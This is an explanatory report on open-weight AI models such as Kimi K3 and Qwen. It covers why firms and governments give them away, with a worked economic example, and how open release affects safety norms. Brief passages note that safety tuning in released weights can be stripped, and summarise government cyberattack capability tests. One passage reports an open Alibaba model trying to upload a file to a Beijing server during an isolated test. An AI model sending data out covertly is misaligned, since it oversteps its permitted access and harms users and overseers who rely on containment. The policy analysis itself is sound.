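# Free open-weight AI models as a strategic instrument, and their effect on global safety norms

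## What an open-weight release gives away

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model, usually at no charge, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developers of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, instead keep the models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did much to popularise open-weight language models with its Llama series in 2023, and by 2026 Chinese firms led in developing them. Free release is an economic puzzle because these models cost a great deal to build. It also raises a question about safety, because the developer loses most of its control over what people do with the model.

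On 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing), the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Customers could use the language model immediately through Moonshot's apps and a paid connection for software developers. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out on launch day that K3 was open in name only until then, because outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the full weights went up on 27 July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

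Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 received 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, some 1.6 terabytes in total. Moonshot also released a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), parts of the software it had used to build and run the model. Research notes on *Kimi K3*, posted on Hugging Face, list six code repositories under permissive licences and a stricter licence for the weights.

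People who download Kimi K3 do not get the data Moonshot AI trained it on. The *Kimi K3* model card, the summary that accompanies the files, has pages of benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no section on training data or safety testing. Users also have to find the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends a linked system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation.

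### The basic terms

Weights are the numbers that make up a model. During training, an algorithm passes large amounts of text through the model and adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing, and their number is a rough measure of a model's size. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, picking 16 of 896 specialised blocks for each fragment of text, but the machine running it still needs all of them available. Anyone with the files and the necessary hardware therefore has the complete working model.

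The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The developer decides who may host the model, which means running it on their own servers and selling access to it. Once the weights are public, any firm with enough chips can host the model, within the terms of the licence.

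Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, for instance. The result is a derivative model, meaning any model made by modifying a published one.

Distillation also passes abilities from one model to another, but it needs no weights. The trainer collects the answers of a capable model and trains a second model on them, so a closed model can lose some of its lead through its answers alone. (US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, a charge that China's commerce ministry rejected.)

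Safety tuning is the part of training that teaches a model to decline or limit harmful help. A refusal is a model declining a request, whether for safety, legal or political reasons. Safety tuning adjusts the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. Closed developers usually add software around the model that monitors traffic and blocks some of it, and a download of the weights would not include this software. For example, Moonshot's benchmark notes report that on an in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, the cyber guard around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped ten tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13.

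### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call models like K3 "open source", a stricter term than "open weight". Nathan Lambert, who gave a guest lecture on the subject at Harvard in October 2026, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate and study the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, count as open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much but not all of their data.

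The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. It is looser than Lambert's version because it does not require the data itself. Prominent releases still fall short of it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and its *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none came with such a description, or "data recipe".

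With weights alone, an outsider can test how a model behaves but cannot check what made it behave that way. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave Scientific American this reason for caution about models of uncertain origin, and added a worry that they might "phone home" with users' data. The second risk seems to me easier to manage. Weights cannot send data by themselves, so the danger lies in the software that runs them and the tools an operator connects to them, and a careful operator can inspect both. Behaviors that a model learned from undisclosed data are much harder to rule out.

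### What changes at publication

A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. Soon after Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3*, a third party put a complete copy, all 96 files, on Hugging Face. If Moonshot deleted its own page, K3 would remain available from that copy and on every private server that holds one.

Moonshot also cannot monitor those copies. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, add protections when people get around the old ones, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists these among the options that an open-weight developer permanently loses. They all depend on controlling access. Moonshot can publish a corrected K3, but nobody has to install it. The released weights keep their safety tuning, though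 AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

Users value open weights largely because the developer loses control of them. A company can run K3 on its own premises without sending data to Moonshot, adapt it to a narrow task, and rely on it for years, because the provider cannot change or retire it. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. Because the risks also come from that loss of control, it is hard to see how a release could keep these benefits without them.

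Few people own the 64 linked accelerators that a model of K3's size needs, so most will use it through a host. A host sees the requests that pass through its servers and can put back the monitoring, filters and bans that the download lacks. The host now decides whether to do so, instead of Moonshot.

Moonshot can still charge for K3 on its own servers, as it did without competition for the eleven days before it released the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, expects API and subscription income to continue even after other companies start hosting the model. Within three days of launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. The company also keeps its name and the standing that attracts investors. Caixin Global put Moonshot's recurring revenue at $300 million a year in June 2026 and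 reported plans for a Hong Kong stock listing and a funding round at a valuation above $30 billion.

Most importantly, Moonshot still decides whether to release the weights of its next version, because one open release doesn't oblige a developer to make another. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 and two months later offered the bigger Qwen3-Max only through an API, according to the model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed.

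### The distance to the best closed models

How much a release gives away depends partly on how the model compares with what people can already use. Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this gap for 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that compares models over several years. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 and the leading open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind by the same measure.

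The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025) was 130 days behind, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind. These figures do not show the gap closing steadily. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the best models inside the laboratories may well be longer.

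Other general measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. A LessWrong post from the spring of 2026, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public test questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers train on material resembling the public tests, and that this raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores. The post also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka's figures do not support. The direction of the trend since 2024 therefore depends on the measure, although open models are clearly closer than they were in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives each generation of models a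 composite score based on the tests of its own time. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

Cyberattacks are the form of misuse that worries governments most immediately. In July 2026 AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. The best open-weight model of the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the networks. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-defended simulated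 networks. It concluded that the gap "has broadly held" while the hacking skill available to everyone has risen (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

A model can do well on general benchmarks but be much weaker at cyberattacks. K3 came close to the best American models on many benchmarks, but in July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it well behind them on cyberattacks. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

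These lags matter for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. A model three to seven months behind the closed leaders offers few abilities that people couldn't already buy. But it lacks the monitoring and user bans that came with the closed models, so an estimate of marginal risk has to consider the missing safeguards as well as the model's abilities. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

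### Three levels of safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation about AI safety. These expectations exist at three levels, and a free model could affect each level differently.

The norm for model behaviour concerns how a model responds to harmful requests. In the British and American tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that use security flaws). Publicly available versions of the American models in the same tests have safeguards that the evaluators had to switch off to measure the models' full ability.

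Developer practice covers what companies do before and after a release, such as testing for dangerous skills or restricting who gets access. Anthropic at first gave its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly capable, to everyone. This comparison comes from Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who wrote *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* for Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in closed models, but the two release decisions still clearly differ.

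In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter defending open-source models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but, according to Caixin Global, again called for mandatory safety testing of the most capable models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights that summer but decided against it.

A default is the behaviour users get when nobody downstream changes anything. Moonshot, for example, warns in its announcement of K3 that when the model meets an ambiguous instruction, "it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf", and advises people who want firmer limits to write them into the model's standing instructions. Those who skip that step get the behaviour that Moonshot's training produced. Hosts and fine-tuners can likewise change what the model refuses to do, while rival developers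 and governments can imitate a popular model's maker, ignore it or react against it. The question is whether the developer of a widely used free model sets the default at any of the three levels, or whether these other parties do.

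## Why firms release models free of charge

The supply of strong free models depends on what their developers gain by publishing them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, estimates the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million. The standard economic explanation for giving away something so expensive is that the giver sells something else that people buy along with it. This explanation fits some of the firms that publish models, but it fits the Chinese start-ups that publish many of the best ones much less well.

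### Commoditizing a complement

Two products are complements when people usually buy them together, as they do cars and petrol. If petrol gets cheaper, more people want cars. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky applied this idea to his own industry in a 2002 blog essay, *Strategy Letter V*. He argued that a company gains when the complements of its product become as cheap as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. His advice was therefore to "commoditize your complements", meaning to make them so cheap and interchangeable that their sellers lose their power over price.

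When IBM licensed an operating system from Microsoft for its personal computer, Microsoft made sure it kept the right to sell the same system to other manufacturers. Hundreds of them copied IBM's machine, computers became cheap and interchangeable, and demand for Microsoft's system rose with every computer sold. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 because it wanted to sell software for web servers. IBM later paid programmers to write free business software because it was becoming a consulting company, and customers who save on software have more to spend on consultants.

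The strategy can also go wrong. Sun Microsystems made its money from computers. It promoted free software, which suited a hardware company, but it also promoted Java, a system that let the same program run on anyone's computer and so made computers more interchangeable. Spolsky asked where Sun could charge more than the commodity price. Gwern writes in *Laws of Tech* that a company has to dominate one layer of a product while it encourages competition in the layers above or below. Sun lacked that dominance.

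Computing power is a complement of an AI model, because everyone who uses a model needs computers to run it. Cloud companies rent out those computers, so they have an interest in cheap models.

### A worked example

Suppose that each task a customer buys needs one unit of a model and one unit of cloud computing. Let *m* be the price of the model and *c* the price of the cloud, and suppose that the number of tasks sold is

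Q = 100 − (m + c).

Running costs are zero. One company has a monopoly on models and another has a monopoly on cloud computing.

The model seller earns m × (100 − m − c). For any cloud price c, this is largest when m = (100 − c)/2. Likewise, the cloud seller earns the most when c = (100 − m)/2. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 per task and buy 33.3 tasks, and each company earns about 1,111.

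If an equally good model becomes free, the cloud seller earns c × (100 − c), which is largest at a price of 50. Customers pay less per task than before and buy 50 tasks, so the cloud seller earns 2,500 and the old model seller earns nothing. The cloud seller's gain is 1,389 per period, so it would benefit from developing the free model itself if that cost less than this gain.

| Case | Model price | Cloud price | Tasks sold | Model seller earns | Cloud sellers earn |
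|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free model, one cloud seller | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Free model, competing hosts | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1,600 between them |

The third row shows what happens when the cloud company publishes the weights and other hosts start to serve the same model. If all the hosts kept their price at 50, the company would need 44% of their combined profits of 2,500 to earn the 1,111 it had before. But hosts usually compete, and if the price falls to 20, combined profits shrink to 1,600 and the company needs 69% of them. Below a price of about 12.7, even all of the profits would be less than 1,111. If the model also costs 500 a period to develop, the company needs 64% of the profits even when the price stays at 50.

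The 44% figure does not depend on running costs being zero. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per task, it is always four ninths, but a different demand curve would change it.

The example gives a better reason to make models cheap than to publish them. A company that owned both the only good model and the only cloud would charge 50 for the pair and earn 2,500 without publishing anything. The cloud company gains because a free model destroys another company's power to charge for models, and a cheap closed model on its own servers might have much of the same effect. Publishing the model also makes it available to people who would never become the company's customers, and assures users that nobody can raise the price later, but it lets other hosts offer the model too.

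### Companies with something else to sell

Alibaba comes closest to the textbook case of giving models away to sell computing, because the Chinese e-commerce group also has the country's largest cloud infrastructure. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that the company benefits from open source because "it will drive demand for AI", and he expected much of that demand to be for inference, or running finished models. In early 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google that also sell cloud services and applications. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit free Qwen models with a significant part of the growth in its AI business. The link is plausible, but the revenue growth does not prove it, because demand for AI computing was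 rising almost everywhere and Alibaba was also selling access to closed models.

Alibaba has a much weaker hold on the complement outside China, because an American company that downloads Qwen can run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. *China's AI competition strategy*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, observes that the platforms hosting Chinese open models take the profits from overseas traffic, and that the developers often cannot benefit from it directly. Alibaba may well collect the 44% at home, but it very probably does not abroad.

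A second difficulty is that a cloud company gains from any good free model, whoever pays for it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* mentions that Alibaba financially backs Moonshot, which develops Kimi, and Alibaba could rent out computers to people who want to run that model. If it also spends heavily on publishing Qwen, it must expect some further benefit, perhaps that developers who start with Qwen will get used to Alibaba's tools and keep using them.

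Nvidia has a simpler interest. It makes most of the accelerators that AI runs on, so it hardly matters to Nvidia which host a customer picks. It can leave the problem of the 44% share to the hosts, and it gains when they undercut each other. In the example, the fall in the cloud price from 50 to 20 raises the number of tasks from 50 to 80, and more tasks need more chips. This interest is consistent with Nvidia's free Nemotron models and Jensen Huang's public defence of open models in July 2026. Spolsky described a small precedent, in which the processor maker Transmeta employed Linus Torvalds to work on the free operating system Linux because every processor needs an operating system.

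Nvidia faces the same danger Sun Microsystems did. If developers adapt free models to run equally well on rival chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, the chips become more interchangeable. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2026 that hardware makers now often have to prove their performance on open models, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026). This common test makes it easier for buyers to compare Nvidia with its competitors.

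Amazon, the largest seller of cloud computing, had the best American open-weight model by December 2026, which is roughly what one would expect from the complement strategy.

Meta earns its money from advertising, and people who run Llama on their own computers see none of its ads. Analysts usually ascribe a defensive motive to Meta. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and argued in 2023 that open release could leave competitors "moatless", without any lasting advantage. Spolsky similarly explained AOL Time Warner's spending on a free browser by saying that an entertainment company did not want anyone to be able to charge for the software people used to reach its material. Meta likewise had reason to avoid depending on another company's models for its own services.

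Such a defensive motive weakens once other companies supply good free models, as Chinese developers have done since 2025, or if the firm starts to see its own model as a product. Tunguz, a venture investor who blogs about software, dates Meta's turn to closed development to 2025. The turn was incomplete, since Kotasthane and colleagues still listed Meta in August 2026 among the American firms that provide open-weight models, though these models lag behind the Chinese ones. Of the large American publishers, Meta had the least obvious complement to sell.

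### Companies that sell only models

Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have no large cloud or chip business behind their models. They sell subscriptions and API access, but publishing the weights lets every other host compete for the same customers. Their position looks like Sun's, and Yang Zhilin recognised the problem before Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi models.

*Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* translates an early 2024 interview in which a Tencent News journalist asked Yang why open models could not catch up. He answered that talent and capital gather around closed models, and that many contributions to open ones are never properly tested because the contributors lack computing power. If he had a leading model, he said, "open-sourcing it is most likely unreasonable" ("irrational" in another translation). He said laggards might do it, or might open small models to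 disrupt the market, because a lagging model was worthless anyway. In another interview from the same period, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he gave a further reason for staying closed. The closed image generator Midjourney was already improving through its users, while the open Stable Diffusion was too fragmented to do so and had to rely on improvements to the basic model.

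In the worked example, a firm needs 44% of the hosting profits only if it could otherwise have earned 1,111 by selling its model. A lagging lab whose closed model would attract no customers gives up no sales by publishing it, so it gains 160 if it captures even a tenth of the 1,600 that competing hosts earn. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says that Chinese AI companies in general "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share".

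By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and an interviewer asked Yang whether this reflected a belief about technology or a market strategy. He said it was both. He thought publication helped Moonshot find customers downstream, though it did not improve the basic model. A start-up could, for instance, train a specialised agent for legal work on top of K2. Unless the licence requires payment, Moonshot earns money from such a start-up only if it later buys hosting or a newer model.

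Releasing a model's weights may bring in paying customers more reliably through publicity. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the American download charts. Customers rushed to subscribe to Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, although the news included its promise to release them. It is hard to say how much of this attention came from openness and how much from the models' quality, since a closed Chinese model that came this close to the American leaders would have made news too.

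Firms also release models to attract recruits. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned the company respect. In the same interview he said that closed development offers only a temporary advantage in the face of disruptive technology. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* lists attracting talent, earning the community's trust and obtaining independent validation as Moonshot's reasons for publishing. Cathay is an investor in Moonshot and has an interest in presenting the policy as sound, but these motives don't require the company to own a complementary product.

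Trust matters most abroad, where buyers may want to keep their documents off servers in Beijing. Outsiders can also test open weights as much as they like, though the results do not always help the developer. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Even so, buyers who can run such tests know more about a model than those with only API access.

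Chinese labs also learn from each other's releases. Lee compares this to a study group. Xu argues that labs which build on published models avoid paying for the same groundwork twice, whereas closed American labs do pay twice. The designs of the two largest Chinese models of summer 2026, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, are evidence of this. Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* compares their use of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each fragment of a text to the others. Qwen3.8 uses a form of attention that needs less computation in 69 layers and the full form in 23. K3 uses 69 and 24, and its lighter form can be read as a refinement of Qwen3.8's.

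But a lab can learn from other labs' releases without making any of its own, because the weights are public and no one can be excluded for contributing nothing. A lab could also publish its methods in a technical report and keep the weights private. Shared learning therefore explains why the Chinese labs advance quickly together better than it explains why any one of them keeps releasing its weights. A habit of reciprocity, or the wish for respect that Liang describes, would have to explain why they continue.

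Competition gives firms a stronger incentive to release models for free. In 2026, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and then Zhipu's GLM-5.2 each took the lead among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days after Kimi K3 launched, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release it openly as well. Once a comparable model is free, a lab gives up little revenue by releasing its own.

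Kotasthane and colleagues add an aggressive version of this motive. They argue that free Chinese models reduce what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge, and so weaken their ability to pay for the next generation. This differs from commoditizing a complement because the target is the rival's main product. A company that also depends on selling model access lowers its own prices along with the rival's. Wendy Chang of MERICS describes the aim as global market share, even without immediate profits. Whether such a firm could ever earn back its losses is a question for competition law.

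Low training costs do not by themselves explain why labs release models free of charge. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, but this covers only the last stage of training, on top of a base model that had already cost millions. Even a model that cost little to make could be sold, so a lab still has to compare what it would earn by keeping the weights closed with what it gains by publishing them. Low costs and state subsidies help a lab survive a poor return, which may be why so many Chinese labs have been able to keep publishing.

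### The shortage of chips

Some observers think Chinese labs publish their models because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. Amit Kumar, writing in The Hindu, distinguished the chips needed to train a model from those needed to serve its users. A lab can reuse the same chips for each training run, but it needs more chips as its users increase, and a mass-market product commonly runs on ten to a hundred times as many chips as its model was trained on. A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies supply the chips for serving users. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that opening a model unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He thinks the shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

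Kotasthane and colleagues reject the explanation that chip scarcity drives open release. They point to reports of idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers and note that older chips can handle most inference. They argue that DeepSeek froze new registrations in January 2025 because it had misjudged a sudden wave of users, not because it lacked hardware in general. Their strongest argument is that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and publishes the most. If scarcity drove open release, the firms with the fewest chips would publish and those with the most would sell access. Meta also released Llama despite having one of the world's largest fleets of chips and facing no export controls.

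The idle-capacity argument does not fit the summer of 2026 very well. Moonshot ran out of capacity for K3, and spare older chips in someone else's data centre would not necessarily have helped with a model that large.

The Alibaba argument is better, but it proves less than Kotasthane and colleagues claim. It shows that firms have other reasons to publish, but a chip shortage may still add to Moonshot's reasons. The argument also depends on which models one counts. Until August 2026 Alibaba gave away its smaller models and sold its largest ones only through its own services, which is roughly what one would expect from a firm with plenty of chips if the shortage explanation is right.

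The explanation has another weakness, which is that a seller who cannot meet demand normally raises the price. In the worked example, a company that controlled both the model and the cloud but could serve only 10 tasks would charge 90 per task and earn 900. If it published the model and other hosts brought the price down to 50, it would earn 500 from the same 10 tasks. Real labs have close competitors and could not charge a monopolist's price, so they would lose less by publishing, but they would still lose money. A lab could also license its weights privately to a few large hosts for a fee. A shortage of chips therefore gives a lab a reason to publish only if it values being widely used, whether for its own sake or for the fame, later customers or influence. Moonshot seems to value all of these, and the shortage means that such a lab loses much less by publishing, because it gives away customers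 it could not have served.

### Keeping the best model closed

Developers that publish some models and withhold others provide the best evidence about motives, since the same firm weighs the same considerations and reaches different decisions. Alibaba has the longest record of this. Tencent Tech traces Alibaba's two product lines, moderate-sized open models and larger closed "Max" models, back to 2024. Qwen3-Max, the closed model of September 2025, fell short of its competitors, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, while the open models released around the same time, Qwen3-VL for images and Qwen3-Omni for voice, offered more to developers.

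In August 2026 Alibaba broke with this pattern by releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) linked the decision to the success of DeepSeek and others in winning a market niche through openness. Customers could use the model through Alibaba's paid cloud from 3 August, and the weights followed on 13 August, about two weeks after those of Kimi K3. Alibaba launched its next Max model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but did not release the weights. It promised to make only smaller versions available, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

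Alibaba withheld both Qwen3-Max and Qwen4-Max, which does not fit the claim that laggards publish their models and leaders do not. Alibaba's own charts show Qwen4-Max scoring 75.7 on one coding test, DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but 48.5 on another, Terminal-Bench, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Yang's remark about laggards depends on the assumption that nobody will pay for the second-best model. Alibaba has a large cloud business with existing customers, so it can probably sell a model that would earn a start-up very little.

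Pressure from free rivals could explain why Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max so soon after Kimi K3 came out. It does not explain why Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, because Moonshot had published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro only twelve days earlier.

The complement strategy explains this case better. Alibaba priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) and $4.50 per million output tokens, and it sells the model through its QwenCloud service and its own applications. A closed but cheap flagship brings customers to Alibaba's cloud without sharing the profits with other hosts, and the free smaller models can keep attracting developers. This is close to the case in the worked example where one company owns both products and has nothing to gain from publishing, which suggests that Qwen3.8-Max was the exception that needs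 explaining. Alibaba's reasons may not have been purely commercial, since by July 2026 Chinese regulators were consulting the company about whether foreigners should keep free access to Chinese weights.

Firms may release smaller open models to win trust, recruits and fame, since they get much of the benefit without giving away their best product. OpenAI and Google also release smaller models openly and keep their best ones closed. In 2024, Yang mentioned small open models as a way to disrupt the market.

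ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps the flagship models behind its Doubao chatbot closed even though it also sells cloud computing, so selling a complementary product is not enough to make a firm publish its best model. ByteDance already reaches a huge audience through its own apps, so it has less need for other people's servers or the attention that a free release attracts. Moonshot has the fewest other ways to reach users and has published its largest models. Among these three Chinese firms, those better able to sell a flagship model on their own seem less willing to give it away.

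If that is right, Moonshot's policy is less secure than its record suggests. Moonshot is close behind the leading closed-model firms, and each successful release brings it more customers and more money for chips. By Yang's 2024 argument, the company would have good reason to stop publishing its best model once it took the lead.

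## Why governments back free models, and when they might stop

A Chinese lab that overtook its American rivals might want to keep its best model to itself, but the government would have a say. Beijing has encouraged open-source AI since 2017 and now treats it as part of national strategy. In October 2026 it also proposed export rules that would cover the largest Chinese models. The US government wants American companies to publish models too, mainly so that the rest of the world does not build on Chinese ones.

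### What Beijing gains

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its current policy in the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has targets for using AI in science, industry and public services. The council called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", a phrase the US House Homeland Security Committee stressed in a November 2026 report. The council also promised to help countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities.

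In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time there in person. He urged other countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

These texts present open source as a service to others. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, draws on Chinese legal scholars and company founders to explain what China gains from it.

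One aim is to make up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. If Chinese labs publish their models, developers abroad can improve them on their own machines. This help may be limited, because Yang Zhilin found that publication did not improve Moonshot's basic model.

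Beijing also wants to help its chipmakers. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. A Chinese chipmaker with the weights of a popular model can adjust its chips and software to run that model well. Liang said domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" CUDA's advantage, though he also said four Huawei chips were equivalent to one from Nvidia.

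The third aim is independence from foreign suppliers. Open weights appeal to ministries for the same reasons they appeal to companies. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars, argue that a closed domestic model would keep data in China and allow oversight, but would still leave a ministry dependent on the model's provider. A ministry, bank or army that has the weights can train the model on classified data offline.

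Finally, China wants influence in developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also set up before Washington offered an alternative. The bank approves loans project by project, whereas anyone can already download Chinese models such as Qwen from Hugging Face. They can do this without joining WAICO, so the organisation has to offer its members something more, such as training.

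The Chinese government could get much of the independence and help for chipmakers by making labs give copies of their weights to ministries, banks and Huawei. Only outside help with development and influence abroad depend on foreigners having the weights. If Beijing came to value those two aims less, it could restrict foreign downloads and keep most of the other benefits.

### Subsidies

Chinese governments support AI both by lowering developers' costs and by paying for use. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Data centres there were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. The government also subsidises API access and buys licences for finished models, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant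 to pay for software. Provincial vouchers cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues.

Kotasthane and colleagues trace the money to China's financial system. Capital controls keep households from moving savings abroad, and most of those savings end up in state-owned banks, which gives the state a large pool of cheap capital. Part of it reaches AI start-ups through government investment funds. The House committee likewise found that leading Chinese developers were absorbing heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

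Most of this support has little to do with openness, since a cheap data centre helps ByteDance run its closed models as much as it helps DeepSeek. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put money specifically into open-source AI, but the sums are in the millions. By comparison, state-led investment in semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014.

### The two loops

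Luong argues that open release could give China a lasting advantage through two feedback loops, one digital and one running through its factories.

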